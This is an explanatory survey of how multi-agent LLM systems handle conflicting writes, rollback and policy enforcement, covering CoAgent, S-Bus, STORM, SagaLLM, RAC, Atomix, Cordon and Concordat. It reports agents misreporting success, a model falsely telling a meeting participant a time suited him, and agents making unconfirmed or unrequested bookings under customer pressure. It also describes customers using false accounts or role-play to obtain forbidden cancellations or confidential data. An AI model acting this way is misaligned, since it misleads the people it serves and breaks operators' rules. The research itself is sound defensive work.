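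Many of an agent's writes also take effect immediately. Optimistic control has to keep changes private until the final check, and locking has to undo the work of an agent that is stopped to break a deadlock. A database can do both for its own rows, but it can do neither for an email to a customer or a change to a running server. The agent may also need to see the effect of such a change before it can continue.

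### A copied fault

Lyu and colleagues measured these drawbacks on Kubernetes, a system for running services on a group of machines. A faulty update had left three services on a bad software version. One agent had to find and repair them. Another had to create a trial copy of one of the three, geo, using whatever version geo was running.

With no coordination, the repair agent listed the services before the copy existed, and the copying agent read geo's version before the repair. The copy got the bad version and kept it, though both agents reported success. If the agents had run one at a time, in either order, the copy would have had the good version. The copy was not yet receiving any traffic, so nothing would have looked wrong until the next release.

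Giving each agent its own set of records to change is a common precaution, but it would not have helped here because the two agents never wrote to the same service. The repair agent's closing check listed the new copy, but the agent decided that the copy was outside its task. A more careful agent might have looked at the copy's version or mentioned the copy in its report, so Lyu and colleagues' claim that no stronger model would have acted differently seems too strong.

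| Method | Time | Version on the copy | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 50.2 s | good | none |
| No control | 31.8 s | bad | none |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 s | good | the copying agent waited about 21 s and redid its task |
| Optimistic control | 63.7 s | good | the copying agent discarded about 32 s of work |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | good | the copying agent changed one setting |

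### How CoAgent notifies and repairs

CoAgent is a layer of software between the agents and their tools. It works as follows:

1. Before the agents start, CoAgent ranks them. The final state must match what they would have produced by running one at a time in that order.
2. Every tool declares which records it reads and writes and, where possible, how to reverse a write. CoAgent uses these declarations to record who has read each record and who has changed it.
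3. When an agent reads a record, CoAgent returns the value that the agent would have seen on its turn. This includes changes by earlier-ranked agents and leaves out those by later-ranked agents, even if they have already happened.
4. Writes take effect immediately. If an earlier-ranked agent writes to a record after a later-ranked one, CoAgent puts the writes into the right order, reversing the later-ranked write if necessary. This step doesn't involve a model.
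5. If an earlier-ranked agent changes a record that a later-ranked agent has already read, CoAgent adds a notice with the new value to the later-ranked agent's conversation. Neither agent has to stop.
6. The notified agent decides whether its plan depended on the old value. If so, it redoes the affected steps and keeps the rest. A notice can also reopen the work of an agent that had finished.

In the Kubernetes case, the repair agent ranked first. When it repaired geo, 15.7 seconds into the run, CoAgent notified the copying agent. That agent read geo's version again, concluded that only the version on its copy was wrong, and corrected it with one tool call, finishing 6.4 seconds after the notice. The run used 1.2 times as many tokens as running the agents one at a time.

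Notices go only from earlier-ranked agents to later-ranked ones, because notices in both directions could keep the agents working forever. Suppose one agent must set x to half of y, another must set y to half of x, and both values start at 8. The first agent sets x to 4 while the second, having read x as 8, sets y to 4. The first agent then receives a notice of the new y and lowers x to 2, the second receives a notice of the new x and lowers y to 1, and so on. If only the second agent receives notices, the first sets x to 4 and ignores later changes to y, and the second sets y to 2 and stops.

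Some writes, such as payments and emails to outsiders, can't be reversed. CoAgent holds these back until every earlier-ranked agent has finished. Suppose that at the restaurant, Ben's agent ranks first but Ana's agent books table 12 before Ben's does. When Ben's agent then books the same table, CoAgent gives it to Ben and notifies Ana's agent. If Ana's agent has already told her the table is hers, she has received a false confirmation. To prevent this, CoAgent would have to hold back the message to Ana until Ben's conversation was over, so she would wait for him much as she would with a lock.

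### Ten tasks built to collide

Lyu and colleagues tested CoAgent on ten pairs of tasks, five from a simulated office and five involving repairs to a Kubernetes cluster. They took one task in each pair from an existing benchmark and wrote the other to conflict with it. They ran each pair ten times with each method. Both agents used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model. A run counted as correct if its final state matched the result of running the agents one at a time, in either order.

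| Method | Speed, relative to one at a time | Tokens, relative to one at a time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | about 1.5 | about 1 | 13% of runs correct |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04 | higher | 0.81 deadlocks per run |
| Optimistic control | 0.93 | 1.83 | 0.95 restarts per run |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 1.15 | within 5% of one-at-a-time correctness |

Locking and optimistic control produced far more correct runs than no control, but lost nearly all the time saved by working in parallel. In the optimistic version tested, an agent that lost a conflict had to redo its whole task without learning which record had changed. Rejecting only the outdated write and explaining why would probably have wasted less work.

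CoAgent's failures occurred when an agent received the notice but misjudged whether the change mattered to its task. This left the final state wrong in five of its 100 runs. CoAgent has no mechanism for catching such mistakes. Its proof that the outcome will match that of running the agents one at a time in some order assumes that each agent would succeed alone, that tools touch only the records they declare, and that notified agents judge correctly. At this failure rate, a restaurant with one such conflict every evening would have a wrong outcome about every 20 days. With only 100 runs, the true rate for this model could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%, and a stronger model would probably do better.

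Tools must declare what they touch, which rules out an ordinary command line, where one command can change almost anything. Lyu and colleagues therefore added a second agent that can read the system but not change it, and builds new tools when the working agent asks. It built 25 tools over 71 tasks of detecting, locating, diagnosing or repairing faults. The working agent completed 63 of the tasks, compared with 45 for an agent with a plain command line. Only one working agent ran at a time, so avoiding conflicts between agents can't explain the gain. Lyu and colleagues think the agent got ideas about what to check from the list of tools.

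### Rejecting outdated writes by rule

Other systems do not use the model to determine whether a change matters. S-Bus guards against the structural race defined earlier, in which two agents commit changes based on the same version of a record. This definition depends only on versions and the order of events, so ordinary code can detect the race without interpreting what the agents wrote.

The S-Bus server logs each record it sends to an agent, along with the record's version, so agents don't have to declare what they have read. When an agent commits a change, the server checks that the record being changed is still at the expected version and that the other records logged for that agent have not changed. In an example from *S-Bus*, four agents are fixing a bug. Two of them read the design of a shared database, and a third then switches that design to a different database system. The first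 two then write a migration script and tests for the old system. Each is changing a record that nobody else has touched, so a version check on that record alone would pass. S-Bus rejects both writes because the shared design has changed.

In one set of tests, agents planned data pipelines together. Without the check, 590 of 639 commits relied on an outdated view of the shared records, compared with none of 638 with it. Under heavier contention, S-Bus and two established databases, PostgreSQL and Redis, together rejected 427,308 writes and let no corrupted records through. S-Bus was therefore no safer than the databases, but it is more convenient because it uses ordinary web requests to infer what an agent has read.

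However, agents also rely on what they remember. Within a single step, only 26.1% of the records they referred to came from reads that the server could see, and the rest came from earlier in the conversation. Keeping the log for the whole session covers more of these, but still less than 70% of the reads that influenced the agents.

S-Bus also made results worse when all the agents wrote to the same document. The final text contradicted itself in every run with the check, compared with 85.6% of runs without it. The check kept every agent's contribution, including conflicting ones, whereas without it later writes erased some earlier ones.

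Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, apply a similar rule to shared code. In their system, STORM, a manager agent divides the work among several engineer agents that edit the same files. STORM accepts a write only if

v_observed(g) = v_current(g) for every file g that the agent has read

If the rule rejects a write, the agent receives the current content of the file it was trying to change and a list of the other files that have changed since it read them. It can then revise its edit without starting the task again. STORM also briefly reserves the file for that agent so that two agents can't keep invalidating each other's edits. The engineers leave short comments in the code explaining the purpose of each change.

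Liu and colleagues tested STORM on 16 Python libraries from which most of the working code had been removed. The agents had to rewrite the code so that the libraries' tests passed. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average share of tests passed per library was:

| Method | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| One agent | 66.4% |
| Four engineers, separate copies merged at the end | 63.8% |
| STORM without comments | 70.9% |
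| STORM | 82.5% |

Without the comments, STORM lost more than half of its lead over separate copies. Sharing intentions through comments evidently helped the agents more than the version check and the shared workspace did. STORM's results were also weaker with other models. With both Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, it scored slightly below a single agent on this measure, although it passed more tests in total because it did better on the largest libraries.

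The rule is too strict in some cases and too lax in others. It rejects an edit to one function if another agent has changed a different function in the same file. It can't block changes that an agent makes from the command line, although STORM can detect them afterwards. Two edits can also be incompatible even when each is based on current files. In nearly all of STORM's failed runs, more than one agent had successfully changed the same file.

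CoAgent's agents can ignore harmless changes, but they sometimes ignore harmful ones too. S-Bus and STORM block the write if any record in the agent's log has changed, even if the change is harmless. For a refund or a booking, a needless retry usually does less harm than missing a harmful change. Lyu and colleagues did not test S-Bus or STORM, so it isn't clear how much slower the stricter rule would be on the same tasks.

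### Do bookings need more than a database?

Yang and colleagues argue in a position paper that developers should prioritize concurrency control in systems with several agents. They say that many failures blamed on poor communication are race conditions. For example, one agent announces a plan, another sends a correction, and a third starts on the original plan before the correction reaches it. Better wording would not help, because the problem is when the messages arrive.

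The paper contains no experiments of its own. It cites work by Cemri and colleagues to show how common such races are. In that work, misalignment between agents, a category that includes races and other problems, accounted for 36.9% of failures. *S-Bus* cites the same work as finding that consistency errors, a narrower category, caused 23–31% of failures in one popular framework.

Yang and colleagues also cite CAID, which gives each coding agent its own copy of the code. It scored 63.3%, compared with 55.5% when the agents shared one copy and 57.2% for a single agent. These results support their claim that uncontrolled sharing can make a group of agents worse than one. But separate copies don't seem to help reliably, since the same design did slightly worse than a single agent when Liu and colleagues tested it against STORM.

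Yang and colleagues argue against relying on better models to resolve conflicts by themselves, because conflicts become almost certain as the number of agents grows, however good the models are, and negotiating in natural language is expensive and hard to audit. A model also can't respond to a write that hasn't been reported to it. CoAgent's results suggest a compromise in which software detects changes and the model judges whether they matter.

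A stronger objection is that ordinary databases already solve the problem. With a uniqueness constraint, the database would reject Ben's booking at 0:50. His agent would still have the whole conversation, so it could read the error and book table 14 in one more step. No agent would hold a lock during the 40 seconds of thought or have to start again. A short transaction in the booking tool would similarly enforce the kitchen's 40-guest limit.

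Yang and colleagues reply that developers can't apply database methods unchanged, because agents are unpredictable and their inference costs far more than a database operation. This is a good argument against wrapping a whole conversation in one transaction. But the objection seems right for table 12, because the reply is much weaker against a short transaction at the moment of booking. The paper itself also recommends building on existing databases because their guarantees are well tested.

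A database can enforce only declared rules, though. Suppose one agent reads that 30 guests are coming and orders 30 portions of fish from a supplier, while another books a party of 8. Both writes are valid, and no constraint connects the supplier's system to the bookings. The faulty copy of geo was similar. Here the first agent must be notified of the new booking, or a program has to compare the two systems later.

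Some databases let several copies of the data change independently and then merge them automatically, so that all the copies eventually agree. Yang and colleagues point out that the copies can agree on an incorrect result. For example, every copy of a merged booking list could contain bookings for both Ana and Ben at table 12.

### Several people, one agent

People sometimes make conflicting requests, which a version check cannot resolve. If one manager asks an agent to close the terrace on Friday and another asks it to take terrace bookings for that day, the agent has to know whose request to follow. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on problems of this kind with a benchmark called Muses-Bench.

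In one test, a model receives requests from 2 to 10 colleagues with different levels of authority and must decide which to accept. A chief executive might order a halt to a project while an engineer asks to continue it. The test scores the selection as

F₁ = 2 × (valid requests accepted) / (requests accepted + valid requests)

The score penalises both accepting a request the agent should refuse and refusing a valid one. Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3%, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each scored 96.9%. Several other recent models did much worse, including GPT-5.4 at 74.4%.

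A second test measures how well the model carries out the requests, using requirements that code can check, such as a word limit. Accuracy was 94.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 86% for Claude Haiku 4.5 when users' requests were compatible, but fell to 86.8% and 62% when they conflicted.

The conflict itself may not explain all of this drop. The researchers also gave four older models each request on its own, with no other users present. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then scored 87.3% on requests from the compatible set but only 66.5% on requests from the conflicting set, so the conflicting set was harder for it even without a conflict. Removing the other users helped GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-30B but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the conflicting set by 7 points.

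Scheduling a meeting was harder still. The agent had to find a time that suited every required participant, and half of the 216 cases included constraints that participants revealed only when asked. The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded 80.1% of the time, compared with 69.4% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 68.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one failure, a participant said he was free on Wednesday only at 11:00 or 14:00. Llama 3 70B booked the meeting for 10:30 and told him that the time suited him too.

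The researchers then repeated the test with a single organiser who knew everyone's calendar and answered for all of them. When participants' constraints were available from the start, the success rates were:

| Agent's model | Several participants | One organiser |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.4% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 68.9% | 90.3% |

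The calendars were the same in both versions, so most of the difficulty came from keeping track of who had said what. Ordinary code could do part of this. If the agent entered each participant's answers in a table, the scheduling tool could reject any time that a required person had ruled out, and Rupert's meeting would not have been booked. The agent would still have to ask everyone and record their answers correctly.

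A language model played the participants, and success rates fell by 3 to 28 points when the researchers replaced it with GPT-4o-mini, which was worse at following its instructions. The comparison between several participants and one organiser is therefore more informative than any single success rate.

### Conflicts on purpose

Neither CoAgent nor STORM was tested with an agent that tried to cause conflicts. S-Bus explicitly assumes that agents cooperate and do not submit false version numbers. Its planned defence, having agents sign their requests, would stop outsiders from posing as an agent but would not stop a genuine agent from misbehaving.

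Muses-Bench includes hostile users only in a separate test, where the agent guards confidential information. Some of these users falsely claim authorisation, apply pressure or use role-play. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never revealed anything to them, but it answered only 60.4% of requests from people who were entitled to the information. This test measures leaks and refusals, so it can't show whether a hostile user could disrupt a schedule or get a colleague's valid request refused.

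A malicious agent could disrupt the others under any of these designs. Under two-phase locking, an agent that never finishes blocks every other agent that needs the records it has locked. Under S-Bus or STORM, an agent that keeps making trivial changes to a widely read record can cause other agents' writes to fail repeatedly. In CoAgent, an early-ranked agent that did the same would flood the others with notices, and they would use tokens to judge each one. If that agent never finished, no agent ranked after it could send a payment.

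Time limits on locks and unfinished tasks would reduce this damage, as would a cap on how often one account can change a record. But an honest customer who decides slowly can look much like a saboteur. A two-minute limit would also have cut off Ana, who needed four minutes to ask her friends.

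## SagaLLM and its successors: undoing what an agent has done

CoAgent can reverse a write when the tool provides a way to do so. Many tasks, however, involve several companies. An agent that books a trip writes to the databases of an airline, a hotel and a railway, and no single transaction covers all three. If the agent books the flight and the hotel and then finds that the railway has no seats, someone has to cancel the first two bookings.

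### A trip that fails at the third step

A saga is a long task split into steps, each paired with a compensation, a second action that reverses the effect of the step. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the idea in 1987 for work that takes too long to run as one database transaction. Each step takes effect as soon as it finishes. If step Tⱼ fails, the system runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order:

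T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ₋₁, then Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this to language-model agents. Its main example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin, then by train to Cologne and home again. Suppose the flight to Berlin costs $800 and the hotel $500, and both have a cancellation fee.

| Step | Result | Traveller has paid |
|---|---|---|
| Book the flight | Confirmed | $800 |
| Book the hotel | Confirmed | $1,300 |
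| Book the train | No seats | $1,300 |
| Cancel the hotel | $450 refunded, $50 fee | $850 |
| Cancel the flight | $700 refunded, $100 fee | $150 |

Every compensation worked, but the traveller has paid $150 and has no trip. The same flight may also cost more if she tries to book it again. A compensation therefore brings the system to an acceptable state, which may differ from the one it started in.

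The order of cancellation matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. The hotel dates depend on the flight, so the system cancels the hotel first. If the rollback then stopped, the traveller would still have a flight and could look for another hotel. If the system cancelled the flight first and then stopped, she could be left with a hotel room in Berlin and no flight there.

Databases can avoid this problem with two-phase commit, in which no participant commits its part until all have guaranteed that they can. Chang and Geng chose the saga because two-phase commit needs more coordination and can leave agents blocked. Every participant must also support two-phase commit, and ordinary web services and email servers don't.

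### What SagaLLM records and checks

SagaLLM first has a model draft an itinerary, which the user reviews. It then turns the chosen plan into a sequence of bookings, each paired with a compensation that cancels it. If a booking fails, the system runs the compensations and replans the affected part of the trip.

To undo an agent's actions, SagaLLM keeps three kinds of record outside the model's conversation. Application state holds the bookings. Operation state holds each step's inputs, outputs, status and compensation (the action that undoes it), along with the model's stated reasons for the step. Dependency state lists which steps depend on which others and under what conditions, such as the hotel's first night matching the flight's arrival. When a step fails, the system uses these dependencies to find what else it must cancel.

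Separate agents validate the work. Some checks cover one agent's output, such as whether the hotel booking covers every night and the total stays within the $5,000 budget. Others compare the outputs of different agents, such as whether they agree on travel times. Each validating agent sees only a short text, because Chang and Geng found that models in long conversations lost track of rules stated at the start.

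In March 2025, the SagaLLM paper compared its system with four models working alone, using four planning problems from REALM-Bench, a benchmark for groups of agents. In one problem, a family is preparing Thanksgiving dinner for 18:00 when the father's flight is delayed by three hours. Claude 3.7's new plan broke rules in the prompt by leaving the turkey unattended in the oven, allowing 30 minutes for an hour's drive and moving dinner to 18:30.

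In another scenario, a traffic accident triples driving times while a wedding guest, Pat, is bringing two friends from the airport. DeepSeek R1 planned for Pat to leave for the airport at 13:00, although he had already arrived there at 12:40. A log of completed actions would have exposed this error.

Chang and Geng claim that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, but they also report that OpenAI's o1 produced a workable plan. Pat had driven for 10 minutes of a 40-minute journey, so o1 tripled the remaining 30 minutes and estimated that he would arrive at 14:30, in time for the 15:00 photographs. SagaLLM's formula for delayed journeys gives the same result. SagaLLM's advantage would be in checking whether Pat had already passed the accident.

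The paper describes these cases one by one and gives no success rates. The problems test scheduling more than recovery, since none requires the system to cancel a booking with a company. The trip to Berlin illustrates the design but was not part of the tests.

### Who chooses the compensation?

In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) criticise SagaLLM for relying on a language model where an error would do most harm. The model writes the code that carries out the plan, chooses the action that reverses each step and works out that action's inputs. If the model invents a booking reference, the cancellation fails or affects someone else's booking.

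Their alternative, RAC, is a layer of code around an existing agent's tools. It logs the start, inputs and result of every call. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the fault looks temporary, then asks a model for another tool. If neither works, it uses the log to reconstruct what happened, runs the compensations in reverse order and adds a report to the agent's conversation. The agent can then decide what to do next without organising the recovery.

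A developer can specify the compensation in advance. For example, the definition of a flight-booking tool can name the cancellation tool that reverses a booking, and the developer can specify that the cancellation takes the confirmation number returned by the booking. If nobody has specified a compensation, RAC uses a model to choose one, as SagaLLM does. Most of the published tests used this fallback, so they mainly compare planning in advance with keeping a log, and provide less evidence about the value of compensations chosen by developers.

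On five REALM-Bench problems whose prompts described the possible disruptions, RAC succeeded in every run and SagaLLM in all but one, according to the main results table. But SagaLLM used more tokens and took longer. On the original wedding problem, it averaged 250,000 tokens and 646 seconds, compared with 10,000 tokens and 15 seconds for RAC. An agent without either system also succeeded every time, using about as many tokens and as much time as RAC.

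Perera and colleagues then added three tasks with failures that the prompt did not mention. The table shows successful runs out of three.

| Task | Agent's model | Plain agent | Agent prompted to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines fail temporarily | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Machines fail permanently | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
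| | GPT-5.4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Third of three flight bookings always fails | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The flight task is closest to a saga, because the agent has to cancel the first two bookings after the third fails. RAC did best with the weaker model, but failed all three runs with GPT-5.4. Perera and colleagues attribute such declines to hallucination. The stronger model needed no recovery layer for permanent machine failures.

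SagaLLM's weakness was replanning. In an extra run of the permanent-failure task with no limits, it went through ten rounds of planning, used 5 million tokens and carried out 34,000 unnecessary compensations. If each had been a hotel cancellation with a $50 fee, they would have cost $1.7 million in total.

The comparison has its own weaknesses. It ran each task only three times, which is very few. SagaLLM's published code didn't run, so Perera and colleagues repaired it themselves after its authors didn't reply to a request for help. On the telephone tasks of τ²-bench, RAC completed 99% while SagaLLM completed 2% and mostly transferred the customer to a person. Perera and colleagues suspect that RAC's recovery prompts caused the high completion rate, in which case the log may have contributed little.

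RAC also assumes that a tool with no known compensation has no side effects. This is reasonable for a tool that prints a line of text, but not for one that sends email, because after a rollback the customer could still have a message confirming a trip that no longer exists.

### Atomix: holding back the email

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) describe Atomix, a system that sorts an agent's actions before they run, according to whether they can be undone. In their example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then sends a confirmation email. Atomix lets the reservations go ahead immediately because it can cancel them later, perhaps for a fee. It holds the email and tells the agent that the message is queued. It can also hold local changes, such as writing a file.

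When the agent has finished its calls, the software running it seals the transaction, after which the agent can't add any reads or actions. Atomix then checks whether earlier work could still affect the result. Each transaction T has a number, e(T), and each resource r, such as a hotel reservation, has a counter called a frontier. The counter reaches a number only when every lower-numbered transaction on that resource has finished. T can commit only if

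frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T has read or changed

Suppose transaction 7 is ready to send its email, but transaction 5 is still changing the same hotel reservation. Atomix holds the email until transaction 5 finishes. If transaction 5 changed something that transaction 7 had read, Atomix cancels transaction 7 and tries it again. Otherwise, it sends the email and treats the reservations as final.

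Mohammadi and colleagues tested the gate on tasks that had to be abandoned for one of five reasons, including a failed tool, a timeout and an outdated read. In these tests, each method could have wrongly sent a message 500 times.

| Method | Messages wrongly sent |
|---|---|
| No transaction control | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Restore a saved state and replay | 200 |
| Reserve first, then confirm | 0 |
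| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email wrongly marked as reversible | 300 |

Every method also delivered all 500 messages it should have sent, so Atomix did not reach zero by blocking everything. The last row shows how much the results depend on the developer's labels.

A broader test used retail tasks from τ-bench with GPT-4.1 and injected faults into the tool calls. A run counted as clean if the task succeeded and left no duplicates or unfinished compensations. With faults in 30% of calls, 57% of runs were clean with Atomix and 7% with the saga. Restoring a saved state reached 53%, which is statistically indistinguishable from Atomix over 30 tasks. The choice between Atomix and restoring a saved state therefore depends mostly on whether the task includes an action that restoring can't undo, such as sending an email.

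Reserving first and confirming later prevented every wrong message and performed about as well as Atomix in a test that combined faults with competing agents. It needed about 50 lines of code for the email tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

Delaying an action is easiest when nobody else is competing for the same item. An email can wait a minute without harm, but a non-refundable airline seat may sell out or become more expensive while the purchase is queued. A temporary hold on the seat would solve this if the airline offered one. The agent must also avoid telling the customer that a ticket is booked while the purchase is still queued, or it will make the same kind of false report as Delta's assistant.

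### Cordon: checking the task as a whole

Some actions look harmless alone but are harmful in combination. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent investigating a service failure. The agent reads a log containing a secret key, summarises the log and drafts a Slack message to colleagues. Reading the log and notifying the team are both part of its job, but the summary could reveal the key. A filter that looks for the exact key may miss a reworded or encoded version.

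Cordon checks all the task's actions together before releasing any. It makes file changes in a private copy, called shadow state, which the agent can read but other programs can't see. It holds messages and other external actions in an outbox. It also records which results contributed to which actions, so it can trace the Slack message back to the log. If the check passes, Cordon copies the file changes to the real workspace and releases everything in the outbox. If the check fails, Cordon discards both.

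Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows with a harmful outcome, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files. An agent without protection caused the harm in all 45. Defences modelled on existing approaches blocked 14, detected five too late and missed 26, while Cordon blocked all 45. The researchers designed the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon's rules cover, so this result doesn't show how well it would handle other kinds. On ordinary τ-bench tasks, the agent scored 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it, a difference within measurement noise.

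Discarding a private copy is also faster and more complete than repairing the original. In 15 trials, Cordon's rollback took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, left no changed files, and let the agent resume its work every time. Restoring the files with Git, a standard version-control tool, left a median of 73 differences because Git's ordinary restore command ignores new files it isn't tracking. Adding a cleanup command fixed most of these cases, but it didn't fix a case where file permissions had changed.

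With Cordon, the average task took 31.4 seconds when a reviewer approved every risky action, compared with 25.6 seconds without Cordon. When the reviewer rejected risky actions, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because many tasks ended early.

Shadow state helps much less with the trip to Berlin, because Cordon can't make a private copy of the airline's database. The flight, hotel and train requests would all wait in the outbox, so the agent couldn't use the confirmed arrival time to choose a train. The train booking could also fail after Cordon had released the flight booking, and the system would then need compensation again. Atomix returns the real flight confirmation immediately, but the airline and other passengers see the booking before the trip is certain.

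### What others do in the meantime

That early visibility can cause harm that compensation cannot reverse. Suppose the agent books the last room in the Berlin hotel, so the hotel turns away a family. Ten minutes later the train booking fails and the agent cancels the room. The hotel's database shows the room as free again, but the family has gone elsewhere and the hotel may not fill it.

Atomix makes later transactions wait for earlier ones on the same resource. This protects other agents that use Atomix, but not the family, who asked the hotel directly. Mohammadi and colleagues accept this limitation so that Atomix can work with unmodified services. A shorter saga reduces the risk. Checking for train seats before booking the room also helps, although another traveller could still take the last seat after the check.

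Even a gate can't make several irreversible actions happen together. If a transaction ends with an email to the traveller and a bank transfer to the hotel, Atomix has to release one before the other. If the email goes out but the transfer keeps failing, Atomix stops and records which action took effect. A person then has to send the traveller a correction.

### When the undo goes wrong

A compensation is also a write, so it can fail, time out or run twice. Because a second refund does more harm than a second cancellation, the refund needs its own idempotency key. The key should be stored with the log so that it survives a crash.

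A request can also arrive after its compensation. If the system tries to cancel a hotel booking while the booking request is still on its way, it finds no booking and continues. The request then goes through, and the traveller has a room that the saga treats as cancelled.

A rollback can miss an action when the tool's response is lost. RAC marks a call as failed when the tool returns an error, but a hotel may have made the booking before its response was lost. If the rollback covers only calls marked as completed, it will skip that booking. In Atomix's retail tests with lost responses as the only fault, 63% of runs ended cleanly with Atomix and 43% with a saga. Each method was tested on 30 tasks, so the gap could be partly due to chance.

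RAC's published procedure also stops at the first compensation that fails and reports the error. If the hotel refuses the cancellation, RAC does not try to cancel the flight. Continuing would recover the fare but leave the traveller with a hotel room and no flight, so whether it should continue depends on the trip and perhaps on the traveller.

When it is unclear whether an action succeeded, the safest course is often to record its outcome as unknown. Agent libOS (Zhang, 2026) leaves such an action marked as unknown after a crash and doesn't automatically send it again. It can request a receipt from services that support this. Cordon likewise doesn't resend an external action unless it has evidence that the earlier attempt did not complete. Both approaches may leave a person to determine what happened, which takes time but avoids repeating an action such as a refund.

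### Could a customer exploit an undo?

The tests in the papers on SagaLLM, RAC, Atomix and Cordon use injected faults, changed circumstances and harmful sequences of actions. None of the papers reports a test in which a customer deliberately triggers a compensation, so the designs are the only basis for judging that risk.

The most obvious danger is an undo that bypasses the policy. Suppose an airline doesn't refund its cheapest fare, but its saga can cancel any flight when a later step fails. A customer who controls a later step, such as the hotel payment, could make it fail and get a refund that the agent would have refused, which would make the rollback code another confused deputy. A customer might also keep a benefit of the purchase, such as a discount code, after getting the money back, or repeatedly tie up seats with bookings that are bound to fail.

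RAC has another vulnerability, because it acts on errors that a language model detects by following a developer's instructions, as well as on errors from tools. If that model reads the customer's messages, a false account of what went wrong might persuade it to start a rollback. CRAFT's simulated customers used similar false accounts to obtain forbidden cancellations, though they persuaded the agent itself rather than a recovery system.

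An operator can make the compensation follow the same refund rules as an ordinary cancellation. But an honest traveller whose train booking failed would then be left with a flight she can't use or return. Booking the non-refundable flight last, once the hotel and train have confirmed, avoids most of this conflict because only the refundable bookings might then need reversing. However, the fare could rise while she waits.

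## Concordat and policy compilers: blocking writes the rules forbid

A gate is ordinary code between the model and its tools that can stop a forbidden write before it happens. *Concordat* (October 2026) tests a gate for one rule, the airline's requirement of an explicit "yes" before any change. Policy compilers turn a whole written policy into code that checks each tool call.

### Hiding the write tools until the customer agrees

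Most agents get the confirmation rule as a sentence in the prompt and can call every tool at every turn. Concordat, a Python library, divides a conversation into states and offers the model only the tools that the current state allows. The airline agent has two states. In the "chatting" state, the model can look up records or transfer the customer to a person. In the "confirmed" state, it can also write to the database.

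A customer message containing "yes", "yep" or "yeah" puts the conversation in the confirmed state, and any other customer message returns it to the chatting state. If the model requests a write tool in the chatting state, the library returns an error and doesn't run the tool. The model can make only one tool call at a time, so the library can update the state between calls.

In the first live run, a model treated an earlier result as unreliable because the tool that had produced it was no longer on the changing tool list. The prompt now states that tools appear step by step and that earlier results remain valid.

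### Customers who push back

The benchmark's simulated customers normally agree as soon as the agent asks them to confirm a change. For a harder test, the researcher told them to be in a hurry. The first time the agent asks, they complain about the question and avoid the word "yes". They say "yes" only if the agent asks again, so an agent can complete every task by asking twice.

| Agent's model | Gate | Runs passed | Runs with an unconfirmed change |
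|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | No | 20 of 50 | 13 |
| gpt-4.1 | Yes | 22 of 50 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | No | 112 of 128 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes | 105 of 128 | 0 |

With cooperative customers, the Haiku agent without a gate made every change directly after an explicit yes, so the pressure seems to have caused its violations. In one gpt-4.1 run, a customer wanted to downgrade a family's flights and pushed back when the agent summarised the change. The agent without a gate then created a booking the customer had never requested. The agent with the gate asked again, got a yes and made the one correct change.

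The gate didn't significantly affect the number of runs passed with either model. In 13 Haiku runs, only the agent without the gate passed. In 11 of these, the agent with the gate had transferred the customer to a person after repeated refusals, while the other agent had made the change. The researcher then added instructions to restate the change and ask again instead of transferring the customer. With these instructions, the gpt-4.1 agent transferred 7 customers with the gate and 11 without it. The researcher didn't test the two versions of the instructions on the same model, so it isn't clear how much the added instructions helped.

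### Full marks for a broken rule

In the first Haiku run under pressure, the agent without a gate made unconfirmed changes in 13 tasks and still got full marks on 8 of them. The customers eventually wanted those changes, so the database ended in the expected state.

Final-state grading misses other violations for the same reason. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, searched 1,368 retail runs from τ²-bench in which agents had no gate. In 17 runs, the agent looked up products before verifying the customer's identity, and 13 of these got full marks. In three others, the agent changed an order's items and later its address, a sequence the shop's policy forbids, and all three got full marks.

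### "Yes, but not that one"

Concordat was guaranteed to show zero violations because its gate and the violation count use the same keyword test. The experiment's real evidence is how often agents broke the rule without a gate and how many tasks they could still complete with one. The researcher read the customer message that preceded each of 49 flagged changes. In 47 cases the customer had pushed back or said something that confirmed nothing, and in the other two the customer had said "go ahead".

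The keyword test would accept "yes, but not that one". A yes also unlocks every write tool until the customer's next message, so an agent could describe one change and make another. The researcher recommends a structured confirmation, such as a button, for real use. If ordinary code filled in the details beside the button and allowed only that change, the customer would be agreeing to exactly the change the agent could make.

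### From a sentence to a decision

Checking that the user said yes doesn't show whether the airline's policy allows the change. The policy permits a cancellation if the passenger booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is for business class, or the passenger has insurance that covers the reason for cancelling. A separate rule forbids cancellation after the passenger has flown any part of the trip.

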